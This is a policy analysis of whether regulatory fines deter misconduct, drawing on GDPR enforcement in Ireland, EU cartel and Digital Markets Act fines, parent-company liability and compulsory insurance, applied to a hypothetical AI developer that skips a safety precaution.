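European regulators imposed about €7.1 billion in fines under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, between May 2018 and January 2026. Ireland's regulator imposed more than half of that sum and has collected about 0.5% of the fines it imposed. GDPR fines are a close precedent for those in the AI Act because they punish rule-breaking rather than harm, have a ceiling tied to worldwide revenue and fall mostly on large technology companies.

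### How regulators set a fine

Article 83 of the GDPR sets two maximum fines. For breaches such as using personal data without a legal basis or sending it abroad without safeguards, the maximum is 4% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. For breaches such as poor security, the maximum is 2% or €10 million, whichever is higher. Regulators must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate, how far the company cooperated, and what it gained or saved by breaking the law. The AI Act's article on fines for model developers does not list that gain or saving as a factor.

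In 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, adopted guidelines for calculating fines from these factors. A regulator first rates how serious the breach is. The fine starts at up to 10% of the legal maximum for a minor breach, 10% to 20% for a moderate one, and 20% to 100% for a serious one. The regulator then adjusts the figure for aggravating or mitigating circumstances, checks that it doesn't exceed the legal maximum, and considers whether the result is effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

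The largest GDPR fine so far is the €1.2 billion that Ireland's Data Protection Commission imposed on Meta, the owner of Facebook, in May 2023. According to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), Meta had sent Europeans' data to the United States without protecting it from surveillance by American authorities. Meta's revenue in 2022 was about $117 billion, or €108 billion at the exchange rate of the time. The fine was therefore about 1.1% of revenue and 28% of the legal maximum, near the bottom of the range for serious breaches. The Board had instructed the Irish regulator to impose the fine, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech*.

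If the European Commission likewise fined the hypothetical developer 28% of the AI Act's 3% ceiling, the developer would pay about $0.33 billion, less than the $0.5 billion a year it saves by skipping its precaution. The breach would be profitable even if the Commission were certain to detect it.

### Who received the fines

A few large cases account for most of the €7.1 billion. Meta's €1.2 billion fine makes up 17% of it, and nine of the ten largest fines went to big technology companies. Eight of those ten came from Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. According to DLA Piper, Ireland has imposed the most in total, at €4.04 billion, followed by France with €1.1 billion and Luxembourg with €747 million. One fine on Amazon accounts for nearly all of Luxembourg's total.

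The total is approximate. Some regulators keep fines confidential, and the French figure may include fines under separate rules on cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. The survey also counts fines when regulators announce them, although companies have successfully appealed against fines in most countries.

The *Google Ireland Limited* page of Enforcement Tracker, an online database of privacy fines, ranks one French fine 13th out of 3,051. Most of those fines must have been small, since the few largest make up so much of the total. Linkomies (2025) points out in *Are data protection fines effective?* that some countries use their powers to fine much less eagerly than others. A company's risk can therefore differ greatly depending on which regulator supervises it, even under the same law and the same ceiling.

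### What companies have paid

Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes the status of each fine. It had imposed 35 fines totalling €4,038,254,500 by 20 April 2026, according to its *Fines* page. The table separates fines on technology companies from the rest.

| Recipients | Fines | Amount imposed | Amount collected | Share collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 13 | €4,035 million | €17.5 million | 0.4% |
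| Other organisations | 22 | €3.3 million | €2.6 million | 79% |
| Total | 35 | €4,038 million | €20.1 million | 0.5% |

Most of the organisations on the list have paid, including banks, universities, a courier company and a credit union that owed €5,000. Several are public bodies, whose fines go to the Irish government's central fund, so the Department of Health's €22,500 payment only moved money within the state.

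Technology companies have paid two fines, €17 million from Meta for a series of data breaches in 2018 and €450,000 from Twitter. Meta's payment makes up about 85% of all the data protection fines Ireland has collected. The Irish Times counts 15 decisions against technology companies, and the companies challenged 13 of them. Two entries in the regulator's list cover two decisions each.

Irish law makes it attractive to appeal a large fine. The regulator cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it, so a company that appeals keeps the money while the appeal continues, and it might win. Even a small chance of overturning a €500 million fine is worth a great deal, whereas the legal fees for appealing a €5,000 fine would exceed the fine itself.

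The total imposed has since grown to about €4.5 billion, of which barely €20 million has been paid, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million over its use of location data. The fine was a much smaller share of the revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, than Meta's fine was of Meta's revenue. Google challenged the fine in court in November (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026). The dating app Tinder also went to court to challenge an €11 million fine from October (The Irish Times, *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court*, 2026).

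### Delayed fines and cancelled fines

A company may still have to pay an outstanding fine in full. Ireland's regulator said in The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* that it considered none of its fines uncollectable. It said many of them depended on a case before the EU's highest court about WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. WhatsApp's €225 million fine dates from August 2021 and was still under appeal in April 2026.

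Some disputes over fines take years to reach the main issues. Ireland fined the professional network LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024, after a complaint made in 2018. The parties then disagreed about what a company could challenge when it appealed against a fine. The High Court decided that the relevant section of Irish law covers only the decision to impose the fine, not the finding that the company broke the rules, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*. Two years after the fine, the case was still at this preliminary stage and was going to the Supreme Court, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026).

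Regulators have won some important cases where courts have ruled on the substance. Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, and the country's Administrative Court upheld the fine in March 2025, though Amazon was reportedly considering a further appeal.

Ireland's €530 million fine on TikTok, for letting staff in China open European users' data, has also largely withstood appeal so far. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the High Court rejected most of TikTok's 11 grounds of appeal and upheld the findings that it broke the law. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) adds that the court confirmed the regulator's right to fine TikTok but left the amount for a later judgment. Judge Mulcahy delivered that judgment, *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner* (2026), on 30 June.

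TikTok seems to expect to pay a lot in legal disputes. The Irish Times' *TikTok’s Irish arm cuts headcount by 600 as legal provisions rise* (2026) reports that TikTok's Irish company had more than €900 million in legal provisions, which are accounting estimates of the probable cost of legal disputes. TikTok's two Irish fines add up to €875 million. If most of the provisions relate to those fines, TikTok has already recorded the fines as a loss but still has the cash.

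The 0.5% collection rate therefore exaggerates how weak the fines are. A late fine still deters, though less than a prompt one. Investigations are also slow. Ireland opened its inquiry into Google in February 2020, examined conduct going back to May 2018 and announced the fine more than eight years after that conduct began. So the eight-year delay assumed in the running example is realistic, and Google's appeal will make the delay in its case longer.

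### Did the fines change what companies do?

Counting the fines paid is easier than showing that they changed companies' conduct. The GDPR began to apply across the EU on the same day in 2018, so researchers who compare companies before and after that date, or European companies with foreign ones, measure the combined effect of new duties, new rights for users and the threat of fines.

To isolate the effect of fines, researchers would have to compare fined companies with similar companies that were not fined. But regulators choose whom to investigate, often after complaints, so the fined companies may have behaved worse from the start. A fine may also deter rivals, who tighten their own practices when they read about it. That would shrink the difference between the two groups and make the fine look less effective than it was.

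Share prices are also an imperfect guide. A fall after a fine would show that investors had learned something costly, but they might be reacting to other parts of the decision. Meta's €1.2 billion fine came with orders to suspend data transfers to the United States within five months and to stop processing the data it had already sent unlawfully. A share price can also rise after a fine if investors had feared a larger one.

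In *Unlocking growth*, Decarolis and Firullo (2025) reviewed the economic research on the GDPR as a whole and interviewed industry experts from companies of different sizes. They conclude that the law raised formal privacy standards, but at a substantial cost that falls unevenly on companies. They also report that European start-ups that rely on data received less venture capital. Amazon, which received the second-largest GDPR fine, paid for the work, and the law firm Clifford Chance wrote its legal overview. The costs they describe come mainly from interpreting and following the rules, so the review offers little evidence on whether higher fines would improve conduct or further reduce investment.

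Decarolis and Firullo found evidence that some small and medium-sized companies do not comply and face less oversight than large ones. The GDPR's fixed sum of €20 million would ruin many small companies, so those that ignore the rules probably do not expect a regulator to notice. This fits the theory that a high ceiling deters little when detection is unlikely. But small companies may also break complicated rules because they cannot afford lawyers to explain them, and industry interviews cannot show which reason matters more.

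TikTok changed its conduct years before it was fined. The Irish inquiry began in September 2021. One of the two breaches it covered was that TikTok's privacy policy did not tell users their data was going to China, which a new policy in December 2022 did. In 2023 TikTok introduced Project Clover, whose measures include storing European data in Europe by default and having outsiders monitor remote access. The fine followed in April 2025. The investigation may have prompted these changes, but TikTok was also under political pressure over its Chinese ownership, so one cannot credit the threat of a fine with all of them.

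The same case shows how much a regulator depends on the company for information. TikTok's staff had told the regulator about the remote access that led to the inquiry. McCann FitzGerald reports that in April 2025 TikTok said it had stored a limited amount of European data on servers in China, contrary to its earlier evidence. The regulator had not discovered those servers in nearly four years of investigation. It opened a second inquiry that July and inspected TikTok's offices.

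Linkomies asks whether large companies worry more about their reputation or share price than about fines, and notes that some companies, such as Vodafone, cooperate, improve their practices and pay their fines. Such cases suggest that a company can stop resisting once it is fined, but they don't show whether it would have improved without the fine.

### Orders to stop

Along with the fine, the regulator ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers to China and make its use of data comply with the law within six months. TikTok fought this order hardest. As Mulcahy (2025) explains in a High Court judgment, an appeal under Irish law automatically suspends a fine but not an order of this kind. TikTok therefore had to ask the court separately to suspend the order, and that request alone took a four-day hearing.

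The Irish Times' *DPC order will cost TikTok $3bn in losses, court told* (2025) reports that TikTok's barrister put the losses from obeying the order at more than $3 billion (€2.6 billion), about five times the fine. TikTok argued that it could never recover most of this money, even if it won its appeal. It had a reason to give a high figure because it was trying to persuade the judge that the order would do irreparable damage. But even if the true cost were half as much, the order would be a much bigger financial threat to the company than the fine.

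The court suspended the order in November 2025 because it considered the risk to users limited and temporary, while the damage to TikTok was almost impossible to quantify, according to RTÉ's *TikTok EU-China data transfers should be allowed during appeal, Supreme Court confirms*. TikTok had to tell its users about the regulator's decision and do what it could to have the appeal heard by March 2026, Irish Legal News reports. The Supreme Court left the suspension in place. But it also confirmed, according to Matheson's *Raising the Bar*, that a company must have a strong case to win one, which may make suspensions harder for later companies to get.

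In June 2026 the High Court cancelled the order and told the regulator to reconsider it, because the regulator had refused to consider one expert opinion on Chinese law and had not properly explained why Project Clover made no difference. Meanwhile, TikTok could keep sending data to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*). Fourteen months after the regulator's decision, TikTok had neither paid the fine nor had to stop the transfers. Because an order can threaten a company more than a fine does, the company will spend more on fighting it, and a court will look harder at the damage it does.

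Regulators have had quicker results by intervening before a product reaches the public. In March 2024 Meta told the Irish regulator it planned to train an AI model on what adults had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. The regulator asked Meta to pause, and Meta later made improvements, according to Linkomies. Meta and LinkedIn both had to explain their AI training more clearly, use less personal data and protect users under 18. In 2025 the regulator reviewed OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and got OpenAI to give users clearer information before the European launch that July.

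These changes took months, and the regulator imposed no fine. The risk of a fine, and of an order delaying a launch, may still have encouraged the companies to cooperate. A company has a strong reason to settle a regulator's concerns when it wants to release a product soon, but it gains from delay once the product is earning money. The changes were modest, however, and none of these companies had to give up its product. The regulator has not declared Meta's or LinkedIn's AI training lawful.

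### From privacy breaches to catastrophes

The AI Act avoids one of Ireland's difficulties, because an appeal against a fine from the European Commission does not automatically suspend payment. A single authority also prevents developers from benefiting by basing themselves in a country with a lenient regulator. But the Commission will face some of Ireland's other problems, including evidence that only the company holds and companies with large legal budgets.

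Privacy breaches are common, so regulators and companies can learn from experience. European regulators received an average of 443 data breach notifications a day in the year to January 2026, according to DLA Piper. The Irish regulator received 16,160 new cases in 2025. Companies can use this experience to judge what attracts regulators' attention and roughly what it will cost. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and a developer that has never caused one may conclude that its precautions are sufficient when it has only been lucky.

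People outside the company often notice privacy breaches, too. Consumer organisations complained about Google's use of location data, and a French non-profit complained about LinkedIn's advertising. People outside an AI developer don't see a skipped safety test, so the regulator has to find it through an inspection or learn of it from an employee.

The harm from a privacy breach is also limited, at least in the form that courts compensate. Ireland's Supreme Court has said that people who suffer only distress should expect "very, very modest" awards. Meta's €265 million fine for a leak that affected 500 million Facebook users came to about 53 cents a user. Companies such as Meta and Google can pay sums like these many times over, so GDPR fines cannot show how a company behaves when the harm exceeds its assets.

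A court might also weigh a dangerous AI model differently from a transfer of data. TikTok won its suspension partly because the risk to users during the appeal seemed limited. If the Commission ordered the hypothetical developer to withdraw its model until it took its precaution, and a court suspended the order for seven months, the suspension would add about a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe and about $3 billion in expected harm. A judge could reasonably refuse to accept that risk, but could also regard it as remote, particularly if the developer could document its losses and the regulator could only estimate the odds.

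Slow investigations would be much more dangerous for the same reason. Ireland took six years and seven months to finish its inquiry into Google, and the users whose location data Google kept can still benefit from the result. If the hypothetical developer went without its precaution for that long, the additional chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would be about 3%.

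## What have competition fines achieved?

The European Commission, which can now fine AI developers, has for decades fined companies for breaking competition law. Most of the evidence on these fines concerns cartels, which are groups of competing companies that secretly agree to keep prices high or divide up customers. The Commission imposed €30.2 billion in fines on cartels between 1990 and April 2021, and court judgments had reduced that sum by only 8%, according to its *Cartel Statistics* (2021). It is less clear whether the fines are large enough to prevent cartels.

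### How the Commission calculates a fine

The European Commission has used the same published method to set competition fines since 2006. The Commission starts with a company's "affected sales", normally its sales of the product concerned in the last full year of the offence. It takes up to 30% of those sales, depending on how serious the offence was, and multiplies the result by the number of years the company took part. For cartels, the percentage is at least 15%. A company that joined a cartel also pays an "entry fee" of 15% to 25% of one year's affected sales, however briefly it belonged.

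The Commission then adjusts the fine, for example by increasing it for a repeat offender or reducing it for a company that played a minor part. Finally, it caps the fine at 10% of the whole group's worldwide revenue in the year before the decision. Competition Policy International's *Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases* reports that the Commission has mostly chosen 15% to 17% of affected sales for cartels and much lower percentages for other offences.

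Suppose a company sells €1 billion of a product each year and fixes its price for four years. If the fine is 16% of annual sales for each year, plus an entry fee of another 16%, it comes to €800 million. If the company sells nothing else, the ceiling cuts the fine to €100 million. If it belongs to a group with revenue of €20 billion, the ceiling is €2 billion and the group owes the full €800 million.

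Even at the lowest rates for cartels, one year's participation produces a fine of 30% of affected sales, so the ceiling reduces the fine whenever the product brings in more than a third of the group's revenue. After five years, the ceiling reduces the fine if the product brings in more than a ninth. Because the calculation multiplies by duration, the fine grows with the length of the offence, but only until it reaches the ceiling.

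A specialised AI developer would immediately reach competition law's cap on fines, because nearly everything it sells depends on its models. At the lowest cartel rates, a one-year breach by the hypothetical developer would produce a $12 billion fine. The cap would reduce this to $4 billion, and the AI Act's ceiling for model developers would reduce it to $1.2 billion. With a 25% chance of detection, a $4 billion fine has an expected cost of $1 billion, twice what the developer saves by skipping its precaution. That fine would still not deter a breach that also gave the developer a lead over competitors worth $1 billion.

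Van den Bosch and Bostoen analysed 492 cartel fines from 2006 to 2020 in *Opening the Black Box* (2023). Under two of the three competition commissioners of that period, some steps of the calculation were so consistent that they call the method a formula. They found no clear evidence that it was biased against American companies. Several US administrations have accused the Commission of such bias, and fines on American AI developers would probably revive the accusation. A consistent method helps the Commission answer it, but a company that can predict its fine can calculate when an offence is worth committing.

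### How often the ceiling reduces a fine

The Commission's breakdown of fines under the 2006 method runs to the end of 2019. The version below excludes companies that received immunity for reporting a cartel, and its last column applies the same percentages to the hypothetical developer.

| Fine as a share of worldwide revenue | Number of fines | Share of all fines | Equivalent for the hypothetical developer |
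|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 199 | 55% | Less than $0.4 billion |
| 1% to just under 3% | 64 | 18% | $0.4 billion to $1.2 billion |
| 3% to just under 9% | 73 | 20% | $1.2 billion to $3.6 billion |
| 9% to 10% | 25 | 7% | $3.6 billion to $4 billion |

More than half of these fines would cost the developer less than the $0.5 billion it saves in a year by skipping its precaution, so they would not deter it even if detection were certain. Only about a quarter of the fines exceeded 3% of revenue, so a 3% ceiling would have left most of them unchanged.

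Fines are often a small share of revenue because large groups sell many products and fix the price of only a few. Newer fines seem to follow the same pattern. The Commission's three cartel decisions in 2025 imposed fines totalling $971 million, according to A&O Shearman's *Global Cartel Fines Surge To Highest Level Since 2021*. In the largest case, the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their trade association for agreeing not to pay the businesses that dismantle old cars. Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report* puts the fines in that case at €458 million, an average of less than €30 million each. That is a tiny percentage of revenue for carmakers that take in tens of billions.

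The ceiling helped more companies than the table shows. Veljanovski (2023), in *An Empirical Assessment of the European Commission’s Cartel Prosecutions, 2010–2019*, counted 54 companies whose fines were reduced because of the ceiling, about a fifth of the 272 the Commission prosecuted in that decade. Some of these companies probably appear in the lower rows because they also received discounts for cooperating.

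Only ten companies had their fines reduced because they could not pay. The Commission requires clear evidence that the fine would seriously threaten the company's survival and that insolvency would destroy much of the value of its assets. It also requires special economic or social circumstances. An AI start-up could probably show the loss of value easily, since much of its value lies in staff who would leave. If the Commission applied a similar test to AI fines, the start-ups with the least to lose in a catastrophe would also have the best case for a smaller fine.

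Large companies can also be hard to punish. Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo write on the economics website VoxEU that governments hesitate to impose fines that might endanger a big bank, and that a government that did so might have to rescue the bank, in effect paying part of the fine itself. A government that considered an AI developer vital to its economy or its army would face the same difficulty.

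### Side effects of using revenue

The same three economists identify three distortions caused by basing fines or ceilings on revenue. One is that specialised companies have lower ceilings, which explains the gap between the €100 million and €800 million fines in the example above. In theory, companies might avoid new markets or split up to lower their ceilings, but Bageri and colleagues doubt that this is common.

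Fines based on affected sales can also raise prices further. Suppose a cartel sells *Q* units that cost it *c* each, receives revenue *R*(*Q*), and has a chance *β* of paying a fine equal to a share *φ* of that revenue. If the authority catches it only at the end of its life, its expected profit is (1 − *βφ*)*R*(*Q*) − *cQ*. The fine works like a tax on sales, and the cartel chooses its output as though each unit cost *c*/(1 − *βφ*). It therefore sells less and charges more than a monopolist would. A fine on profit would not have this effect, because the price that maximizes profit before the fine also maximizes it afterward.

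Bageri and colleagues simulate a market in which each unit costs 30 to make and nobody will pay more than 100. A monopolist would charge 65. A cartel with a 40% chance of being caught at the end of its life and fined 30% of revenue would charge about 67. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay, would be 11.4% lower than under the monopolist. In the benchmark case, the authority stops the cartel 70% of the way through its life, and consumer surplus is 7.8% lower. The researchers invented the demand curve and assumed that managers take a possible fine into account when they set prices.

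This price effect hardly matters for AI. A 25% chance of a fine of 3% of revenue works like a 0.75% tax on revenue, which would barely change the price of a chatbot. Higher prices are also the harm that a cartel does, but they would, if anything, reduce the danger from an untested model, because fewer people would use it.

The third distortion is more relevant to AI. The same illegal profit can lead to very different fines because the ratio of revenue to profit varies between companies. Among the cartel members that Bageri and colleagues studied, Nippon Electric Glass and Panasonic had the most extreme ratios. If both were fined the same percentage of revenue, their fines would differ about twentyfold relative to profit. This comparison is rough because it uses each company's total profit, not its profit from the cartel.

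High research costs widen this gap because they reduce profit without reducing revenue. Two AI developers might each save $0.5 billion by skipping the same test, while one has ten times the other's revenue but spends almost all of it on computing power. That developer's maximum fine would be ten times larger, even though both gained the same amount from the breach.

Bageri and colleagues would base fines on illegal profit, which courts already estimate when victims claim damages. American cartel guidelines do this in part, by limiting a company's fine to the highest of $100 million, twice the gain and twice the loss to victims. If no catastrophe had happened yet, that ceiling would be $1 billion for the hypothetical developer, slightly less than the AI Act's. It would rise to $3 billion if the breach also brought a lead worth $1 billion. A fine of twice the gain makes a breach unprofitable,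 however large the gain, if detection is more likely than not and the court estimates the gain correctly.

### Do cartels still pay?

A cartel gains from its overcharge, the amount by which it raises prices above the competitive level. A 2008 study by Bolotova and Connor compared overcharges with the total fines and damages cartels later paid. *An Empirical Inquiry into Cartel Overcharges and Cartel Fines* (Haucap, Karacuka and Inke, 2025) reports that the study found average penalties of 18.9% of affected sales and average overcharges of 27.8%. At those averages, a cartel would have made money even if it had been certain of being caught. Half of the cartels paid less than 4.9% of affected sales. More harmful cartels also tended to pay smaller fines, which Bolotova and Connor attribute to guilty pleas and to leniency for companies that confess.

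Other economists dispute the size of the overcharges. The estimates come from court rulings, official reports and academic studies that use different methods. Boyer and Kotchoni (2015) corrected them for likely biases and found an average overcharge of about 15.5%. This is below the average penalty, but a cartel would still profit on average unless its chance of being caught was above about 82%.

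The Commission's own method leads to a similar conclusion. If it charges 16% of annual sales for each year of a cartel, plus a one-time entry fee of 16%, a company with steady sales in a four-year cartel owes 20% of its sales over those years. Van den Bosch and Bostoen cite research that puts the median overcharge at 20% as well. A longer cartel would collect more in overcharges than it paid in fines, even if detection were certain, because it pays the entry fee only once. In a study of European markets by Smuda (2014), the average cartel lasted more than eight years. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the profit from cartels, since higher prices drive some customers away and victims can sue for damages.

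The fine needed to deter a cartel then depends on the share of cartels that authorities catch, which is unknown because nobody can count those that stay hidden. To remove the expected gain from a 20% overcharge, the fine must be 40% of affected sales if authorities catch half of cartels, and 160% if they catch one in eight. Van den Bosch and Bostoen say there is no good estimate of the probability, and scholars using different estimates disagree about whether the Commission's fines are too low or too high. The Commission will face the same uncertainty about AI developers, with far fewer cases to learn from.

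A better test of fines is what happened when they rose. Haucap and colleagues compared cartels under EU jurisdiction with cartels elsewhere, before and after the Commission adopted its 2006 method. In the EU, fines rose relative to sales, and overcharges fell by about 21 percentage points relative to the rest of the world, where they were rising. Bageri and colleagues had predicted the opposite effect on prices. Managers may not plan around fines so precisely, or they may fear that a very high price will attract attention.

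The result is encouraging for supporters of fines, but it covers only detected cartels and relies on the same disputed overcharge estimates. Haucap and colleagues also found no clear change in the absolute size of government fines, which makes it hard to attribute the fall in prices to fines. And a cartel can respond to a larger fine by moderating its prices, while a developer that skips a safety test may have no similar way to make its breach less severe.

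Repeat offending was rare. Veljanovski found that seven of the 272 companies prosecuted in the 2010s were repeat offenders, and only two of those had a previous conviction. That could mean that fines deter reoffending, or that companies learn to hide their cartels better. Another 46 companies faced prosecution for several offences each, 167 in all. These companies had not necessarily reoffended after a fine, but the general threat of one had evidently not deterred them.

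In the 2010s the Commission also relied entirely on cartel members to report their own cartels, according to Veljanovski. It gave up €17.8 billion in fines through discounts for confessing and settling, more than the €16.3 billion that companies paid. The first member to provide enough evidence can escape its fine entirely, and later ones can receive up to 50% off. Even with members' help, investigations completed from 2017 to 2019 took an average of 5.5 years. In about half of the cases, the cartel seemed to have stopped before anyone reported it.

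Leniency works because each member of a cartel knows that another might confess first. A developer that skips a test on its own has no accomplice who could confess. Two developers that secretly agreed to weaken their testing would be more like a cartel, and an offer of immunity might lead one to report the other.

Haucap and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Mariuzzo, Ormosi and Majied of 339 listed companies that the Commission prosecuted for cartels. Fines and reputational damage acted as substitutes, so fines had more effect on companies whose reputations didn't suffer. If the same is true of AI developers, fines would be most useful against dangers that customers don't notice, such as weak security around a model's weights.

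### What changed at Google

In July 2026 the Commission fined Google twice under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest online platforms may use their power. It fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting how app developers tell customers about cheaper offers outside Google's app store. The Commission had already fined Apple and Meta under the same law in April 2025.

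*Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the search fine was 0.13% of the yearly revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, for a breach that lasted 28 months. The law allows fines of up to 10%. At 0.13% of revenue, the hypothetical developer would pay $52 million, about a tenth of what it saves in one year by skipping its precaution.

Google began changing its products before the European Commission announced the fines. The Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the company had started testing new ways of presenting shopping, hotel and flight results, and had already introduced new terms for app developers. The Commission called this good progress but had not finished assessing the changes. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, complained in The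 Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) that compliance meant removing useful search features and weakening safety protections in the app store.

The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply, after which it could impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily revenue. With revenue of about €350 billion a year, the maximum rate is roughly €48 million a day, so the payments would exceed both fines in less than three weeks. A penalty that grows until the company complies can deter a continued breach however much the company has already gained, because it only has to exceed what the company would gain by continuing.

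Earlier fines had not solved the problem. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and shopping was among the services in the 2026 decision. The newer law is broader, so the two offences were not the same. The Commission said it had taken recurrence into account in 2026, but the search fine was less than a fifth of the 2017 one. The Straits Times puts Google's total fines for anti-competitive practices at €10.38 billion over nearly two decades, about 3% of Alphabet's revenue for a single year.

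Van den Bosch and Bostoen note that EU courts overturned two large fines in 2022, one of €1.06 billion on the chipmaker Intel and one of €997 million on its competitor Qualcomm. Political pressure may also keep fines down. The Trump administration has threatened tariffs over Europe's treatment of American technology companies, and most of the leading AI developers are American.

### Making the parent company pay

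Competition law can deal with companies that put risky work in a poorly funded subsidiary. The Commission fines an "undertaking", which consists of the highest parent company it holds liable and all of that parent's subsidiaries. The parent has to pay if the subsidiary cannot, and the maximum fine depends on the whole group's revenue.

EU courts presume that a parent company controls a subsidiary if it owns all or nearly all of the shares. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 2009 in a case about the chemicals group Akzo Nobel. The parent can try to prove that the subsidiary decided its conduct independently, but that is difficult. The Digital Markets Act also applies to parent companies. The European Commission's search decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), is addressed to Alphabet and every company it controls, even though an Irish subsidiary provides the service.

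Suppose the hypothetical developer moved its most dangerous model into a subsidiary with $1 billion in revenue and $100 million in assets. The 3% ceiling would be $30 million if only the subsidiary's revenue counted. If the whole group's revenue counted, the ceiling would stay at $1.2 billion and the Commission could collect the fine from the parent, so the move would not reduce the fines the developer could face. In the United States, toxic pollution rose after the Supreme Court gave parent companies more protection, which suggests that a parent's liability can affect how carefully its subsidiaries behave.

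The AI Act may not work the same way, because Article 101 refers to the revenue of "providers" and does not mention undertakings. A court may therefore have to decide whether SpaceX's revenue counts towards a fine on xAI.

Parent liability also requires a shareholder that controls the company. If a dozen investment funds own a start-up and none of them controls it, the Commission can collect only what the start-up owns.

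## Would compulsory insurance help?

An insurer can supply money that a developer and its owners do not have. An insurance mandate would legally require a developer to hold liability insurance, which would pay part of any damages, before running its most capable models. Nearly every US state already has such a rule for cars. A mandate would get more money to victims. It would also make a catastrophe less likely if insurers could tell careful developers from careless ones and had enough reason to treat them differently.

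### What insurance does to the motive for care

Insurance by itself weakens a company's motive to take care, because the insurer bears the loss. This problem is called moral hazard. According to Trout, insurers counter it by charging riskier customers more, making them pay part of each claim, inspecting them, and refusing to cover those that ignore safety standards. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. In Trout's model, insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

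Shavell showed in a 2005 paper that the effect of compulsory liability insurance depends on whether insurers can observe how careful a company is. If they can, a careful company pays a lower premium, and with full cover it has the right incentive to take care, however few assets it has. If they cannot, the premium is the same however careful the company is, and a fully covered company loses nothing by being careless. A mandate may then make the company less careful than it would be uninsured.

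Without insurance, halving the 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe is worth $0.25 billion a year to the hypothetical developer. Suppose the law makes it buy $20 billion of cover, roughly the most that Trout thinks insurers would provide for one company. An insurer that charged exactly the expected loss would charge $0.2 billion a year without the precaution and $0.1 billion with it. That $0.1 billion saving raises the value of the precaution to $0.35 billion a year, but the developer still refuses it because it costs $0.5 billion.

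| Compulsory cover | Yearly premium without the precaution | Premium saved by the precaution | Value of the precaution to the developer | Buys it for $0.5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | $0.25 billion | No |
| $20 billion, same premium regardless of care | $200 million | None | $0.25 billion | No |
| $20 billion, premium equal to the expected loss | $200 million | $100 million | $0.35 billion | No |
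| $20 billion, premium three times the expected loss | $600 million | $300 million | $0.55 billion | Yes |
| $50 billion, premium equal to the expected loss | $500 million | $250 million | $0.5 billion | Indifferent |

Insurers would plausibly charge a premium well above the expected loss. They charge extra for uncertainty, as Trout (2024) points out in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, and few risks are more uncertain than catastrophic AI harm. The extra charge makes the precaution worth buying, but a careful developer would then pay $300 million a year to insure against an expected annual loss of $100 million. Some useful projects might not go ahead at that price.

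Moral hazard is worst for accidents that the developer could have paid for itself. Suppose the developer also has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $20 billion accident and could halve that chance for $50 million a year. Without insurance, it would take the precaution because doing so would save it an expected $100 million a year. With full cover at a fixed premium, the precaution would save it nothing. A deductible, the part of a claim that the customer pays, would restore the incentive if it exceeded $10 billion. The catastrophe is different because the developer would lose its own $50 billion with or without insurance.

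### Would an insurer insist on the precaution?

An insurer could make the precaution a condition of cover. Under a mandate, a developer that lost its cover would have to stop work, which would probably cost it far more than $0.5 billion. The threat of refusing to pay a claim works on ordinary customers but would have little influence on the developer. After a $1 trillion catastrophe, the developer would be bankrupt with or without the insurer's $20 billion, so a refusal would hurt only the victims.

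But the insurer might not want to impose the condition. If premiums equal expected losses, the precaution saves the insurer $0.1 billion a year and costs the developer $0.5 billion. A rival insurer could drop the condition, charge $0.1 billion more and win the developer's business. The developer would be $0.15 billion a year better off after counting the extra risk to its own assets.

An insurer without rivals could sell the developer the same exemption, though fear of a huge loss might stop it. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) explains that volatile losses force insurers to hold more capital, so an insurer may value the precaution at more than the average claim it prevents. Legislators could also write minimum precautions into the mandate, but then the state would again need to know what makes a model safe.

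Trout argues that even crude pricing helps, because a premium based on a company's size or the scale of its deployment makes the company pay in advance for doing more of a risky activity. With $20 billion of cover, the premium would do little to discourage that activity, because the developer would pay $200 million a year, or 2% of the $10 billion of harm its work can be expected to cause annually.

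### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power is the best-known case of compulsory insurance against disasters that could ruin the company responsible. In the 1950s, private insurers would not fully cover a reactor at any price electricity companies could afford. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits operators' liability and requires them to arrange cover. The limit encouraged private investment in reactors, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

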